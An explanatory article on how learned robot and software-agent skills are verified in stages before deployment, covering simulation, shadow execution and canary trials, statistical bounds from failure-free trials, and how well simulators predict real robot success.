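# Staged verification of learned robot and agent skills before real deployment

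## What staged verification is and what each stage puts at risk

Staged verification is the practice of testing a learned skill in steps, starting where a failure does no harm and ending in ordinary work, where a failure can break things or hurt people. Engineers use it for robots, driverless vehicles and software agents. A *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, and a *skill* is a policy or program that performs one kind of task and that its owner can replace with a new version. Engineers can learn little about how a policy will behave by reading its code, so they have to run it or prove something about it. Any test or proof done before real work leaves out some of the conditions the policy will face there.

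### A new grasping skill

A robot arm over a warehouse conveyor belt uses suction cups to lift packages out of a pile and set each one on a small vehicle. Its current grasping skill works fairly well. A team has trained a new version, the *candidate*, which should drop fewer packages, and wants to know whether to deploy it.

The example resembles Robin, a fleet of Amazon robot arms that handles up to 5 million packages a day, described in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023). A learned estimate of each pick's chance of success replaced hand-written rules, such as preferring larger packages or those on top. The paper distinguishes three kinds of failure: the arm finds no pick it can reach without a collision, drops the package, or lifts two at once. A candidate can fail less often overall and still fail more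 often in one of these ways.

Candidates can also arrive too quickly for each one to get a week of live trials. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), a fleet of 16 robots received an updated policy every 50 training steps during a four-hour session.

Tests differ mainly in whether the candidate's picks move anything. In a *closed-loop* test, if the candidate pulls out a box and the pile slumps, the next camera image shows the slumped pile, and the candidate has to deal with it, even in a simulator. In an *open-loop* test, the candidate only proposes picks, which don't affect the pile or the next image. An open-loop test can expose a bad choice, but it can't show the combined effect of ten slightly bad choices in a row.

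The team begins in a simulator, a program that computes motion and contact from physical laws. One run of the policy from a starting situation to the end of the task is a *rollout*. The team can run thousands of rollouts overnight with heavier boxes, slicker wrapping or a badly aligned camera. Engineers can also measure one workcell and calibrate the simulation to match it, which makes the simulation a *digital twin* of that cell. The remaining difference between the candidate's behaviour in simulation and on the real arm is the *sim-to-real gap*.

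The next stage uses a *world model*, a learned model that predicts future observations from past observations and actions. The team trains it on recordings from the warehouse, and the candidate then acts inside the predicted video. The team doesn't have to write down the physics of objects such as a half-full plastic bag, but the predictions are less reliable the further the candidate strays from what the recordings contain.

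The warehouse also has logs of every pick the working version made and how it ended. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these logs to estimate how a new policy would perform. The estimates become unreliable when the new policy favours picks that the old version never tried. Robin's earlier rules placed picks as close as possible to the centre of a package, so the logs held little about picks near the edge. For one of their training sets, Li and colleagues replaced about 41,000 of some 395,000 picks with picks spread at random over the packages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the same weakness in a pricing simulation, where off-policy evaluation ranked the candidate policies incorrectly when the log lacked the states they visit.

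A formal check is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, the candidate never breaks a stated rule, such as a rule against commanding the gripper to a point below the belt. The proof guarantees this for every case where the assumptions hold, but not for other cases.

The candidate then moves to the live warehouse, starting with *shadow execution*, in which it receives the current camera images and proposes picks while the working version moves the arm. The team learns where the two versions disagree and how often the images are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the situations in the training data. In the next stage, a *canary trial*, the candidate acts for real on a small, monitored share of the work, with a stopping rule. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023) describes a broadly similar live comparison at Amazon, in which six experiment groups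 each received a small percentage of the fleet's picks. When pick points were chosen at random on the package, ranking picks by the learned estimate raised the success rate from 90.57% to 93.10%, or about a quarter fewer failed picks. Full release puts the candidate on every arm, with the option of *rollback*, which restores the previous version after a failure or a breached limit.

A stage's *coverage* is the share of situations encountered in real use that the stage has tested. Its *exposure* is the amount of real activity during testing in which a failure could do harm. The first four stages have no exposure, and shadow execution has almost none.

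| Stage | What is real | What is modelled | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Who or what could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (closed loop) | The candidate | Arm, packages, contact, camera images | Collisions, gross errors, weak spots across many invented piles | Failures that depend on physics the simulator omits or gets wrong | Nobody |
| World-model rollout (closed loop) | The candidate; the first images | Every later image | Failures in scenes that look like this warehouse | Results of actions rare in the recordings | Nobody |
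| Recorded-data evaluation (open loop) | Past piles, picks and outcomes | Outcomes of picks nobody made | Whether the candidate prefers picks that went well before | The worth of picks missing from the log | Nobody |
| Formal check (no trial; a proof) | The candidate's program, or a part of it | Its surroundings, as assumptions | Any breach of the stated rule within the assumptions, or the absence of one | Whatever the rule and the assumptions leave out | Nobody |
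| Shadow execution (open loop) | Live images, current packages, timing | Outcomes of the candidate's proposals | Disagreements, unfamiliar inputs, slow or malformed answers | What the candidate's own picks would lead to | Nobody directly; the working version could slow down if the two share a computer |
| Canary trial (closed loop) | Everything, on a small share of the work | Only the inference from that share to the rest | Actual drops, jams and damage, if they are common | Rare failures; conditions absent from the chosen cells | Packages, the arm, people nearby |
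| Full release (closed loop) | Everything, everywhere | Nothing | Rare failures and effects on the whole fleet | How the old version would have done on the same day | The same as in the canary trial, in every cell at once |

There is no single agreed order for the stages. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives six steps: offline evaluation on held-out scenarios, simulator stress tests, replay in a digital twin, shadow mode beside the production controller, a limited canary with guardrails, and full release once the team has tested rollback and monitoring. An earlier chapter starts instead with unit tests of the code, which check that actions are within bounds and the reward is computed correctly, and has no separate offline step. Neither list includes a world model or a formal proof. Bista's running examples come from network control, and Bista warns that shadow mode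 and canaries may look different in robotics. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, use a different sequence for robot skills, which starts with compatibility checks.

The vocabulary also varies. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) uses "shadow mode" for a training method in which control of the live system switches between an existing controller and the learner. This differs from shadow execution as used in the table because the learner acts on the live system.

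### Gates and their two errors

A *gate* is the condition a candidate must meet to move from one stage to the next. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a simulation test for pick-and-place arms, has a typical gate that requires the candidate to reach thresholds on five measures at the same time. A gate can also attach conditions to a pass. *ROBOGATE* uses its simulated failures to derive operating limits for one make of arm, among them objects lighter than 0.94 kg and a friction coefficient above 0.49. Half the simulated picks succeed at that friction coefficient, so a warehouse used to success rates above 90% would want a much higher minimum.

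A gate can go wrong by passing a bad candidate or by rejecting a good one. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company releases its web software, explains that defining "acceptable behavior" too strictly fails good versions, while defining it too loosely lets bad ones through. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are bad. A gate that stops 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones passes 2 bad and 72 good. If the team tightens it to stop 95% of the bad and 30% of the good, it passes 1 bad and 56 good, so stopping one more bad candidate means rejecting 16 more good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm the bad candidate would have done, and it is easier to justify if the candidate would have crushed someone's hand than if it would have dropped a parcel.

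Rejecting a good candidate is not a harmless error either, since the old version goes on dropping packages in the meantime.

Adding gates in series rejects more good candidates and lets fewer bad ones through. If each of the six gates before full release independently rejects 5% of good candidates, about 26% of good candidates never reach release. If each gate misses half of the bad candidates, only one in 64 should pass all six. The second figure is much less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that the gates miss different faults. Suppose a supplier switches to a slippery new wrapping that is absent from the simulator, the world model and the logs. All three tests then miss the same fault, so passing all three is little more evidence of safety than passing one.

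### Why the cheap stages usually come first

Operations researchers call the question of what to test first the sequential testing problem. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews the known results. In the simplest case, a system is sound only if it passes every test, testing stops at the first failure, and test *i* has a cost *c*ᵢ and a probability of failure *q*ᵢ. If the outcomes are independent, the expected cost is lowest when the tests run in increasing order of *c*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ.

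We can see why with two tests, A and B. Running A first costs *c*_A + (1 − *q*_A)*c*_B on average, since B is only needed if the skill passes A. Running B first costs *c*_B + (1 − *q*_B)*c*_A on average. Running A first therefore costs less exactly when *c*_A/*q*_A is smaller than *c*_B/*q*_B.

Suppose a simulation costs 1 unit and fails 30% of candidates, while a canary trial costs 100 units and fails 20%. Running the simulation first costs 71 units on average, compared with 100.8 for running the canary trial first. But the stage that costs less should not always go first. A digital twin that costs 60 units to build and fails only 5% of candidates has a cost-to-failure-rate ratio of 1,200, compared with 500 for the canary trial. On these figures, the canary trial should go first, because that order costs 148 units on average instead of 155. Potential harm normally reverses this order. If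 expected damage raises the cost of the canary trial to 500 units, its ratio becomes 2,500 and the twin should go first.

The formula uses the same cost for a canary trial regardless of the candidate. This matters for robots because a candidate that has passed simulation is less likely to drive a warehouse gripper through the belt, so the early stages make the later ones safer as well as rarer. That added safety is a stronger reason to run the harmless tests first than the money saved. The link between stages also means that their outcomes are not independent. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, which in practice means that no fast general method is known, so teams order their stages by judgement.

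### Where robots depart from web software

Canary trials, shadowing and rollback come from companies that run websites. Google's chapter gives a basic example in which a new version fails 20% of requests but receives 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. The same calculation applies to robots, though the errors are different in kind. On a fleet of Robin's size, 5% of the work is up to 250,000 packages a day, so a 20% failure rate would mean up to 50,000 botched picks in a day if no one intervened.

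Web releases are tested by running both versions on separate servers and comparing them over the same hours, but two versions cannot control one robot arm at once. Qin and colleagues give this as one reason that tools for web releases do not transfer directly to robots, and their system runs the shadow copy in a parallel simulator. The other ways to compare versions live each have a flaw. The team can put the candidate on some arms and keep the old version on others, but Robin's cells differ in layout, arm model and gripper, and even robots of the same model differ in hardware and calibration. For that reason, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested its policies on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 trials per robot for each task. The team can also replace the old version on one arm and compare this week with last week, but Google calls this risky even for websites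 because so much else changes over time. Finally, the versions can take turns on the same arm, pick by pick or hour by hour, but each then has to start with the pile the other left.

Undoing a release is also harder for a robot than for web software. On the web, as *Canary Release* on Martin Fowler's site explains, rollback means sending users back to the old version. The warehouse team can restore the old skill just as quickly, but that doesn't repair the torn package. Switching skills also needs care, since the arm may be holding something. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that stopping one robot can obstruct another or interrupt the support of a load they carry together. It also observes that trial and error is useful only when the body can tolerate the trial. Tests of web software can do harm too, so the difference is one of degree. Google's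 example of a dangerous test is sending artificial traffic to a billing system, which might charge real credit cards.

The main difference is how much each input depends on what the system did before. Most requests to a website don't depend on which version answered the last one. Google mentions exceptions, such as a reply from the canary that changes what the user asks next, but treats them as imperfect isolation. For a robot, this dependence is normal. After each Robin pick, successful or not, the process starts again on a scene that may be the old pile slightly altered. A candidate in shadow execution is therefore tested only on piles left by the working version. If the candidate tends to clear the front of the belt first and leave a steep wall of boxes at the back, even a month in shadow will not produce such a wall, and the candidate will first have to handle one in the canary trial,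 with real boxes.

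## What failure-free trials can prove

Suppose the new grasping skill makes 300 test picks without a failure. It may be perfect, or it may fail once in 200 picks on average and have been lucky. No finite test can distinguish these cases with certainty, but 300 picks without a failure make high failure rates implausible, and a short calculation shows how high a rate is still plausible.

### The rule of three

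Let *p* be the probability that a pick fails. Assume that *p* is the same for every pick and that no pick affects another. Each pick then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* picks in a row succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. For 300 picks without a failure, the exact bound is 0.99% and the approximation is 1%.

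Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written mainly for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Aronson explains in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* that if no patient in a trial of 1,000 has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

| Trials | Upper bound, no failures | 3/*n* | Upper bound, one failure |
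|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Robotics papers often use trial counts near the top of this table. The 60 trials per robot and task in *Learning from Fleet Experience* could not have shown a failure rate below 4.9%, even if all had succeeded. To show a failure rate below 1%, a team needs 299 trials if all succeed and 473 if one fails.

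The bound means that a skill with a failure rate above 1% would get through 300 picks without a failure at most 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. The team also has to fix the number of trials in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure, almost any skill will eventually complete 300 picks in a row without one. A team that wants to check results as they come in needs a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks.

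When failures are rare, the volume of work matters as much as the method. Amazon's Robin fleet would need 3 million picks without a dangerous failure to bound the rate of such failures at one in a million. A canary trial on 5% of the fleet's work would take 12 days to reach that number. But a rate of one in a million would still mean five dangerous failures a day across the whole fleet.

### Driving to a proof

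*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles by 2015, though driverless fleets have driven far more since.

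Tests for more common events require much less driving. Reported injuries occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles and reported crashes at 190, so the corresponding tests take 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles.

The 275-million-mile test also often rejects fleets that are safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would pass only 5% of the time, one twice as safe about 22%, and one ten times as safe about 74%. A test that allows some deaths can pass more of the safer fleets, but it requires more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that it is safer. The required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates, so demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes over time.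 It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### Older limits from aviation

Engineers had met this problem in aircraft software more than twenty years earlier. Civil aviation required a rate below one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They ask what a failure-free test could show about whether software meets such a requirement.

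Suppose the software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and that the assessor began with no idea of its failure rate λ and treated every value as equally plausible. After the clean run, the probability density of λ is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours, e^(−λ*t*), over that density gives

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has even odds of lasting another thousand. To have even odds of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

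Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

Neither paper implies that testing is useless at ordinary levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit. The claim a test can support depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. They also noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The doubt then shifts to the simulation and to the program that decides whether each run succeeded.

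### Two stages with a shared blind spot

If one test can't reach the required level, several together might, but multiplying their miss rates is valid only if the tests miss independently. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea in software design, where separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

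However, no feasible test can establish that independence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but these fail together once in 10 million. A test lasting 100 years would probably see no joint failure, so it wouldn't reveal the difference. Butler and Finelli also recount an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude from the evidence that separate versions do help, though how much is disputed.

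In the same way, the same cases can be hard for more than one test stage. Suppose candidate skills contain 100 defects, and simulation alone would catch 60% of them and shadow execution alone would catch 50%. If the stages miss defects independently, simulation leaves 40 and shadow execution catches half of those, so 20 remain.

Now suppose that neither stage can detect 40 of the 100 defects, perhaps because they appear only after the candidate's own picks have reshaped a real pile. Simulation catches the other 60. Shadow execution catches 50, all of which simulation has already caught. The individual catch rates are still 60% and 50%, but shadow execution catches no additional defects, so 40 remain.

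From the two catch rates alone, the team can conclude only that between 0 and 40 defects remain. It also needs to know how many of the defects that simulation missed are caught by shadow execution, which is 20 out of 40 in the independent case and none in the other. In normal use the team sees only the defects that are caught, so if shadow execution finds nothing after simulation, the candidates may be sound or the two stages may have the same blind spot. The team can check by planting known defects and running both stages on all of them, but it can plant only the kinds of defect it has thought of.

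### Starting from earlier evidence

The rule of three ignores anything known about a car before its first mile. Developers normally know a lot by then, and a Bayesian calculation can include it. The calculation starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it as miles accumulate. But few people can honestly state a whole distribution, and when the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape.

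Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the car's fatality rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no real car's rate could fall. Many priors fit those statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer.

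With no deaths in the test, the least favourable prior has only two points. It puts probability θ on a car that only just meets the goal and the remaining 1 − θ on a car only just worse than the claimed rate *p*, where clean miles are least able to expose it. The odds in favour of the good car start at θ/(1 − θ), and each clean mile multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − *p*). A 95% conclusion requires odds of 19 to 1, so the number of miles is approximately

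*n* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human rate and the engineering goal, ε, at a hundredth of it. With 90% prior confidence that the goal has been met, the requirement falls from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10%, it rises to 476 million. The formula gives the same mileage as Kalra and Paddock's at about 49% prior confidence, although "95% confidence" means something different in the two methods. At 95% prior confidence, it requires no miles because the assessor already has the required confidence in the conclusion. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stronger than the engineering goal.

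A single death during the test more than cancels the reduction in required miles that the prior provides. With the same 90% prior and a floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the requirement under the theorem rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the least favourable prior now assigns the 90% probability to an almost perfect car, and even one death is so improbable for that car that the worse car becomes the more likely explanation.

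So the 90% needs good support. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing it from simulation without failures, verification of the safety subsystems, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Their favoured case is a car whose learned driver has a simpler backup that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as a system that brings the car to a safe stop. A warehouse arm with a separate force limiter would fit the same pattern.

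A development method's historical record is harder to use. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an assessor who started with no opinion should expect the next success with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight on products similar enough to count, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. A product also counts as a success only if it reached its target reliability, which may take years of use to learn. A researcher who co-wrote the conservative Bayesian work conceded in a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims are still hard to prove. If the prior rests on both simulation and shadow execution, any kind of failure that both miss will make the prior too optimistic.

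Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for being "candid" rather than "conservative", because a cautious bound can lead to a bad decision later. Suppose the grasping skill now in use fails on 0.8% of picks and a candidate has just made 300 picks without a failure. A team that compares 0.8% with the candidate's upper bound of 1% keeps the old skill, even though the old skill would complete 300 picks without a failure only about 9% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst-case prior for one question, such as confidence in a bound, isn't the worst case for another, such as the expected failure rate, so reusing it can make the answer too optimistic.

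A team can also predict safety over a shorter period at each step. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run without failure has at least a 95% chance of continuing without failure for a further period up to a nineteenth as long. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more developed version called confidence bootstrapping, in which a conservative prediction over a limited future period governs each stage of deployment, and safe operation during that stage tightens the next prediction.

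### Dependent trials and changed conditions

All these figures assume that trials are independent, given the failure rate. Suppose the 300 failure-free picks came from 30 piles, ten from each. If the pile alone determines whether picks succeed, the team has effectively run 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. In practice the effective number of trials is somewhere between 30 and 300, and the team can't tell where from a record with no failures.

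*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to cases where the assessor doubts that successive miles are independent. Surprisingly, in its driverless-car example, a few failures can allow confidence to grow towards certainty, and consecutive failures require more miles than scattered ones. This may be because an unbroken run of successes could come from a reliable car or from one whose outcomes tend to repeat until conditions change, and isolated failures are evidence against the second explanation.

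The bound also applies only to the mixture of situations in the test. Suppose 10% of the packages are plastic bags, and the candidate fails on 5% of bags and on nothing else. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, and it has about a 22% chance of completing 300 picks without a failure. If bags make up 60% of the work in December, the same skill fails 3% of the time, three times the bound. Separate bounds would have shown how weak the evidence on bags was, since about 30 of the picks involved bags and 30 clean trials support a bound of only 9.5%. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components, uses a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

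Moving from simulation to a real arm is an extreme change of conditions. A billion simulated picks without a failure put a very tight bound on the failure rate in the simulator, but the real arm's rate may differ. Connecting the two rates requires some real trials. Prediction-powered inference, for example, uses a few real results to correct many simulated ones.

### How much evidence a new version inherits

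The strictest view is that trials of earlier versions don't count as evidence for a new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software that the claim covers. A fleet that updates its policy several times in an afternoon would then never collect 300 trials of any one version.

The reason for the strictness is that a correction can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that the possible damage has no upper limit. Retraining a neural network is riskier than editing a line of code, since it can alter behaviour in situations unrelated to the original failure. Littlewood and Strigini also show why repeated corrections improve reliability less and less. Frequent faults are found first, leaving the rare ones, and in data from some large systems about a third of the faults caused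 an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Discarding all of version A's miles still seems wasteful if version B is probably better. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second number, φ, the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A. Suppose A has driven the 69 million clean miles needed to support its own claim. If φ is 100%, all of those miles count for B, and it needs no further test. If φ is 99%, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as A needed.

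The last figure follows from the assessor's stated beliefs, though it looks absurd. The 90% prior confidence was about A. The assessor is only 80% confident that B is no worse. The other 20% is the chance that A is excellent and B is not, and B's own miles can reduce it but A's clean record can't. If the team can justify 90% confidence in B directly, assessing B from scratch works better. With these priors, A's record can make a separate test of B unnecessary only if φ is at least about 96%. The same calculation applies when one version moves from one city to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends this approach by giving the old evidence partial weight, whereas common practice either keeps all of it or discards it.

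In conventional engineering, 96% confidence can come from making small changes to a trusted design whose parts interact simply enough to analyse. Engineers can rarely argue this way about a retrained network, so most of the support has to come from running both versions on the same simulated piles and recorded images. Those comparisons can establish that B is no worse than A only in the situations they contain.

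## Physics simulators and digital twins compared with real robots

Comparing an old and a new grasping skill in simulation is useful only if simulated picks have roughly the same outcomes as real ones. Researchers check this by running the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot and comparing the scores. In these studies, the better simulators usually rank policies about correctly but predict each policy's failure rate less reliably.

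### How a simulated trial works

A physics simulator stores the position and speed of every object and robot joint. It renders an image from a simulated camera, and the policy turns that image into an action, such as a new gripper position. A model of the robot's motor controller converts the action into forces. The simulator then calculates which objects touch, how hard they press on each other and whether they slip, and moves everything forward in tiny time steps before rendering the next image. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) used 500 steps per simulated second, and a consumer graphics card still ran their tests about seven times faster than a real robot could.

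When the rollout ends, a success check uses the stored positions to determine, for example, whether the package is on the vehicle. The check is exact, but it can test for the wrong thing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, point out that benchmarks often report success rates above 95% for grasping an object without checking which part of it the gripper holds. When they required the gripper to hold the correct part, the best policy they tested succeeded 80% of the time. In the warehouse, a check of only the package's final position would count a crushed package as a success.

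Someone also has to specify the objects, their starting positions and the success check for every test. Automated tools can do some of this work, but many of the tests they build are unusable. In *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent constructed kitchen tasks, and 62% of its 20,323 attempts passed the physical checks.

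### Calibrating a digital twin

To turn a general simulator into a digital twin of one warehouse cell, the team has to match the cell's shapes, cameras, arm movement and materials. The shapes come from a 3D scan. The team measures each real camera's position and lens properties and gives its simulated counterpart the same values.

Matching the simulated arm's movement to the real arm's requires *system identification*, which means adjusting a model until its output fits recorded data. Li, Hsu and colleagues replayed recorded commands in the simulator and tuned the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to minimise the average distance between the real and simulated gripper positions, plus a similar term for rotation. Before tuning, the simulated arm missed a can that the real arm had picked up using the same commands, but after tuning it picked up the can.

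Materials are harder to match, because a camera can't measure weight or friction. Li, Hsu and colleagues took typical densities from web searches and a language model, and set friction according to the type of material. A twin built this way can match the site much more closely in appearance than in behavior. A scan of the warehouse would capture the shape of a half-full plastic bag, but not how its contents shift when the arm lifts it.

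### Ranking policies and predicting failure rates

Suppose *N* policies have real success rates *R*₁ to *R*_N and simulated success rates *S*₁ to *S*_N. The usual measure of agreement is the *Pearson correlation*:

*r* = Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*) / √[Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² · Σ(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)²],

where *R̄* and *S̄* are the averages. If we plot real against simulated success, *r* is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no linear trend.

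Li, Hsu and colleagues point out two weaknesses. A simulator that orders the policies correctly gets a lower *r* if the points lie on a curve. And if all the policies perform about equally well, small random differences can change *r* drastically. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the two orderings, avoids the first problem but ignores how far apart the policies are. They therefore proposed the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV:

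MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| · **1**[(*S*ᵢ < *S*ⱼ) ≠ (*R*ᵢ < *R*ⱼ)].

The last factor is 1 if the simulator ranks policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success among the pairs ranked wrongly. It then averages these values over all policies, so a perfect ranking gives 0.

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 30% of the time on real robots. A simulator that swaps the first two has an MMRV of (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. A simulator that swaps the last two has an MMRV of (0 + 0.45 + 0.45)/3 = 0.30. Spearman's correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although the second mistake is much worse.

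Neither *r* nor MMRV measures whether the success rates themselves are right, as this example shows:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| B | 60% | 92% | 32 points |
| C | 70% | 94% | 24 points |

The simulated scores are in the same order as the real ones and linearly related to them, so *r* is 1 and MMRV is 0. But a gate that required 90% success in simulation would pass all three policies, including one that fails half its picks on the real robot.

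A simulator can also estimate success rates accurately but correlate poorly with real results. If three policies succeed 90%, 91% and 92% of the time on real robots and 92%, 91% and 90% of the time in simulation, *r* is −1, but no simulated rate is off by more than two points.

A safety gate that compares a failure rate with a limit needs an accurate rate, but a correct ranking is enough for choosing which of ten candidates to try on the real arm. A correct ranking could also be enough for a gate that only requires the candidate to be at least as good as the working version, if the team knows and accepts the working version's real failure rate. The ranking would have to be correct for each type of failure that matters, such as crushed packages and double picks, but the studies below mostly compare overall success or progress on a task.

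### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

Part of the gap comes from simplified physics, which policies can learn to exploit. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained nine navigation policies in a simulator, then tested them on a small wheeled robot in a real room and in simulation using a scan of that room. Each policy made 45 runs in each setting, and the 405 real runs took 40.5 hours. Under the settings of a 2019 simulated competition, nearly all the policies reached their goals almost every time in simulation, but their success on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18.

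One cause was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped. The policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles. When Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off, the correlation between simulated and real success rose to 0.844. On a second score, which also rewards short paths, the number of policy pairs that simulation ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five, out of 36.

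Kadian and colleagues also tried adding random errors to the simulated robot's movements to imitate a real robot's imprecision. The correlation was highest with no added errors, which suggests that the simulated errors did not match the real robot's. The improved correlation may be somewhat optimistic, because they chose the settings from 22 combinations using the results of the same nine policies, and the settings might work less well for other policies. Some simulated scores still differed considerably from the real ones after tuning. For example, one policy scored 0.58 on the path-length measure in reality and 0.44 in the tuned simulator.

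A policy trained on real recordings cannot have learned the simulator's flaws, but simulated images are unfamiliar to it. Li, Hsu and colleagues studied this case in about 1,500 evaluation rollouts using SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for two common research robots. To match the real scene's appearance, they placed the simulated arm and objects in front of a photograph of the real background, then copied real colours and textures onto the arm and objects.

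The comparison covered six policies on three tasks with one of the robots: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The correlation averaged 0.924 and the MMRV 0.056. A simpler method, which scores policies by how closely their actions match recorded demonstrations, did worse, with a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. One of the six policies came from the beginning of training, and including a policy this weak makes a high correlation easier to reach.

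Li, Hsu and colleagues also measured how much individual mismatches contributed to the gap. Joint settings that followed the real arm's path less closely raised the MMRV for picking up a can from 0.031 to as much as 0.100. On the drawer task, real and simulated success rates differed by an average of 27 points without visual matching and 14 points with full matching. Matching the drawer's and robot's textures but keeping the artificial background increased the difference to 33 points. Li, Hsu and colleagues suspect that mixing realistic and artificial parts in an image can do more harm than making the whole image artificial.

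Small visual details can greatly affect a policy's success rate. One policy never succeeded with the arm's original simulated colour, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the adjusted colours. A second policy was much less sensitive to colour. To check whether this difference occurred only in simulation, the researchers covered the real arm in gift wrap, which again hurt the first policy's performance more than the second's.

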